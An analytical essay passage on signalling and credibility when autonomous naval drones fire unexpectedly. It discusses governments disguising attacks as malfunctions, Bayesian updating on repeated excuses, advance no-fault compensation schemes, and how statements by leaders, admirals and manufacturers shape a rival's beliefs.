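Governments sometimes fire weapons by accident. In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. It helped that the missile was unarmed and that no others followed. India's inquiry later blamed officers who had not followed procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them. The first explanation was at best incomplete, although the launch does seem to have been an accident.

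Governments sometimes invent technical faults. After Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, Iranian officials blamed a problem with the plane. They admitted the truth three days later, by which time videos and foreign intelligence had made the story hard to maintain. A drone boat that fires during heavy jamming would leave less evidence to contradict a false account.

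Blaming the software may not earn much forgiveness. In a second experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, experts thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops by accident than when the accident involved only human operators. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* suggests a possible motive, the wish to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine", and adds that people tend to see intentions where there are none. The finding may not fully apply here, because the experts were Americans judging imaginary American deaths and the sunken southern boat had no crew. But the people on the fishing boat may have died, and their families are unlikely to accept a coding error as an excuse.

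A dishonest northern government might therefore prefer to blame a tired operator. That would also seem consistent with its pledge, since a person would have approved the shot. But it would then have to produce the operator's console record or explain why there wasn't one.

The same excuse also becomes less believable each time it is used. Suppose the southern government initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the north stages attacks and calls them malfunctions. An honest navy has a 5% chance of a serious malfunction in any six months, while a navy that stages attacks has a 50% chance of reporting one. After one report, the south's estimate rises to about 53%, and after another in the next six months, to about 92%. The second figure is too high if both incidents came from one fault that the north had failed to fix, so the south should ask what the north changed after the first.

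### Accepting responsibility in advance

The northern government could avoid much of this argument by promising in advance to take responsibility for every shot its boats fire. It would compensate the victims and withdraw the type of boat involved, whether the shot resulted from an order, a rule or a fault. A government that had ordered an attack could then no longer avoid these consequences by blaming the software.

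The main advantage of a fixed payment for any shot is that outsiders would need to know only whose boat had fired. Suppose an opportunist gains 10 from an attack disguised as a malfunction. If the south has a 10% chance of proving that someone ordered it, the penalty must exceed 100 to deter the attack. A fixed payment by the north need only exceed 12.5 if the south can identify the boat 80% of the time.

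An honest navy could afford this. If the payment were 15 and the chance of a malfunction were 2% a year, it would expect to lose 0.24 a year, which it could reduce by testing its boats better. An opportunist that staged one attack a year would expect to lose 12.

Governments have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 treaty, they must pay for damage their space objects cause on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. The comparison with autonomous weapons is limited, because the Soviet Union had little military reason to drop a satellite on Canada, while a navy may have good reason to sink a rival's boat.

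An opportunistic government could make the same promise and refuse to pay, so it would be safer for a neutral country to hold the money. If sinking a boat were worth 30 to the attacker, a payment of 15 would not deter it. The southern navy, or a third party, might also feed a northern boat false signals to provoke a shot and make the north pay. The north would want an exception for such tricks, but it could then blame every attack on false signals. A better compromise might be for the north to pay first and recover the money if an investigation found that someone else had caused the shot.

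Southern politicians might treat a payment as an admission that the north had attacked them, so both governments should agree beforehand on wording that says it settles only financial responsibility, not anyone's intent.

### Leaders, admirals and advertisers

The southern government will also judge the shooting by what northerners have said about their boats. The prime minister promised that a human would approve any decision to fire, but suppose an admiral told graduating officers that the boats "never wait for permission", and the manufacturer's brochure calls them fully autonomous. CSET notes that signals sent together can reinforce or contradict each other.

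How much each statement matters depends on how much more often an opportunistic government's people would make it.

| Statement | Likely under a restrained government | Likely under an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| The prime minister promises human approval | 90% | 60% |
| The brochure advertises full autonomy | 60% | 80% |
| The admiral says the boats never wait | 10% | 30% |

Suppose the southern government initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the north will show restraint. The promise and the brochure together move that estimate to about 53%, and the admiral's remark lowers it to about 27%. The brochure has little effect because manufacturers tend to boast regardless of what their customers plan. An admiral's unguarded remark is more informative because an admiral knows how the crews train.

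The calculation treats the three statements as independent. If the admiral only repeated a line from the brochure, the south should not count the two as separate evidence. It may be tempted to anyway, because people who doubt conciliatory gestures but believe hostile ones will remember the speech better than the pledge.

Mixed messages can weaken threats too. If the southern president warns that autonomous boats will answer any attack, and an engineer then tells a newspaper that the boats cannot tell a warship from a ferry, northern planners will suspect a bluff. The engineer's remark is believable partly because he could be fired for it.

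Companies' signals are especially hard to interpret. CSET warns that companies may assess the costs of a signal differently than governments do, and that officials may misread signals about technology they do not know well. A foreign analyst who assumed that a company spoke for its government would have misunderstood the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Even a single company can seem inconsistent, as Anduril did when it described the operator's role with its Altius drone.

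The northern government cannot stop every admiral from boasting, but it can correct the record quickly and in public. If it reprimands the admiral and makes the manufacturer withdraw the brochure, it accepts a small loss that an opportunist might prefer to avoid. Silence would suggest the admiral was right. CSET also recommends focused dialogues with competitors to clarify assumptions, and the two navies' yearly meeting would be a good place for one. Northern officers could ask their southern counterparts which of the three statements they had believed, and why.
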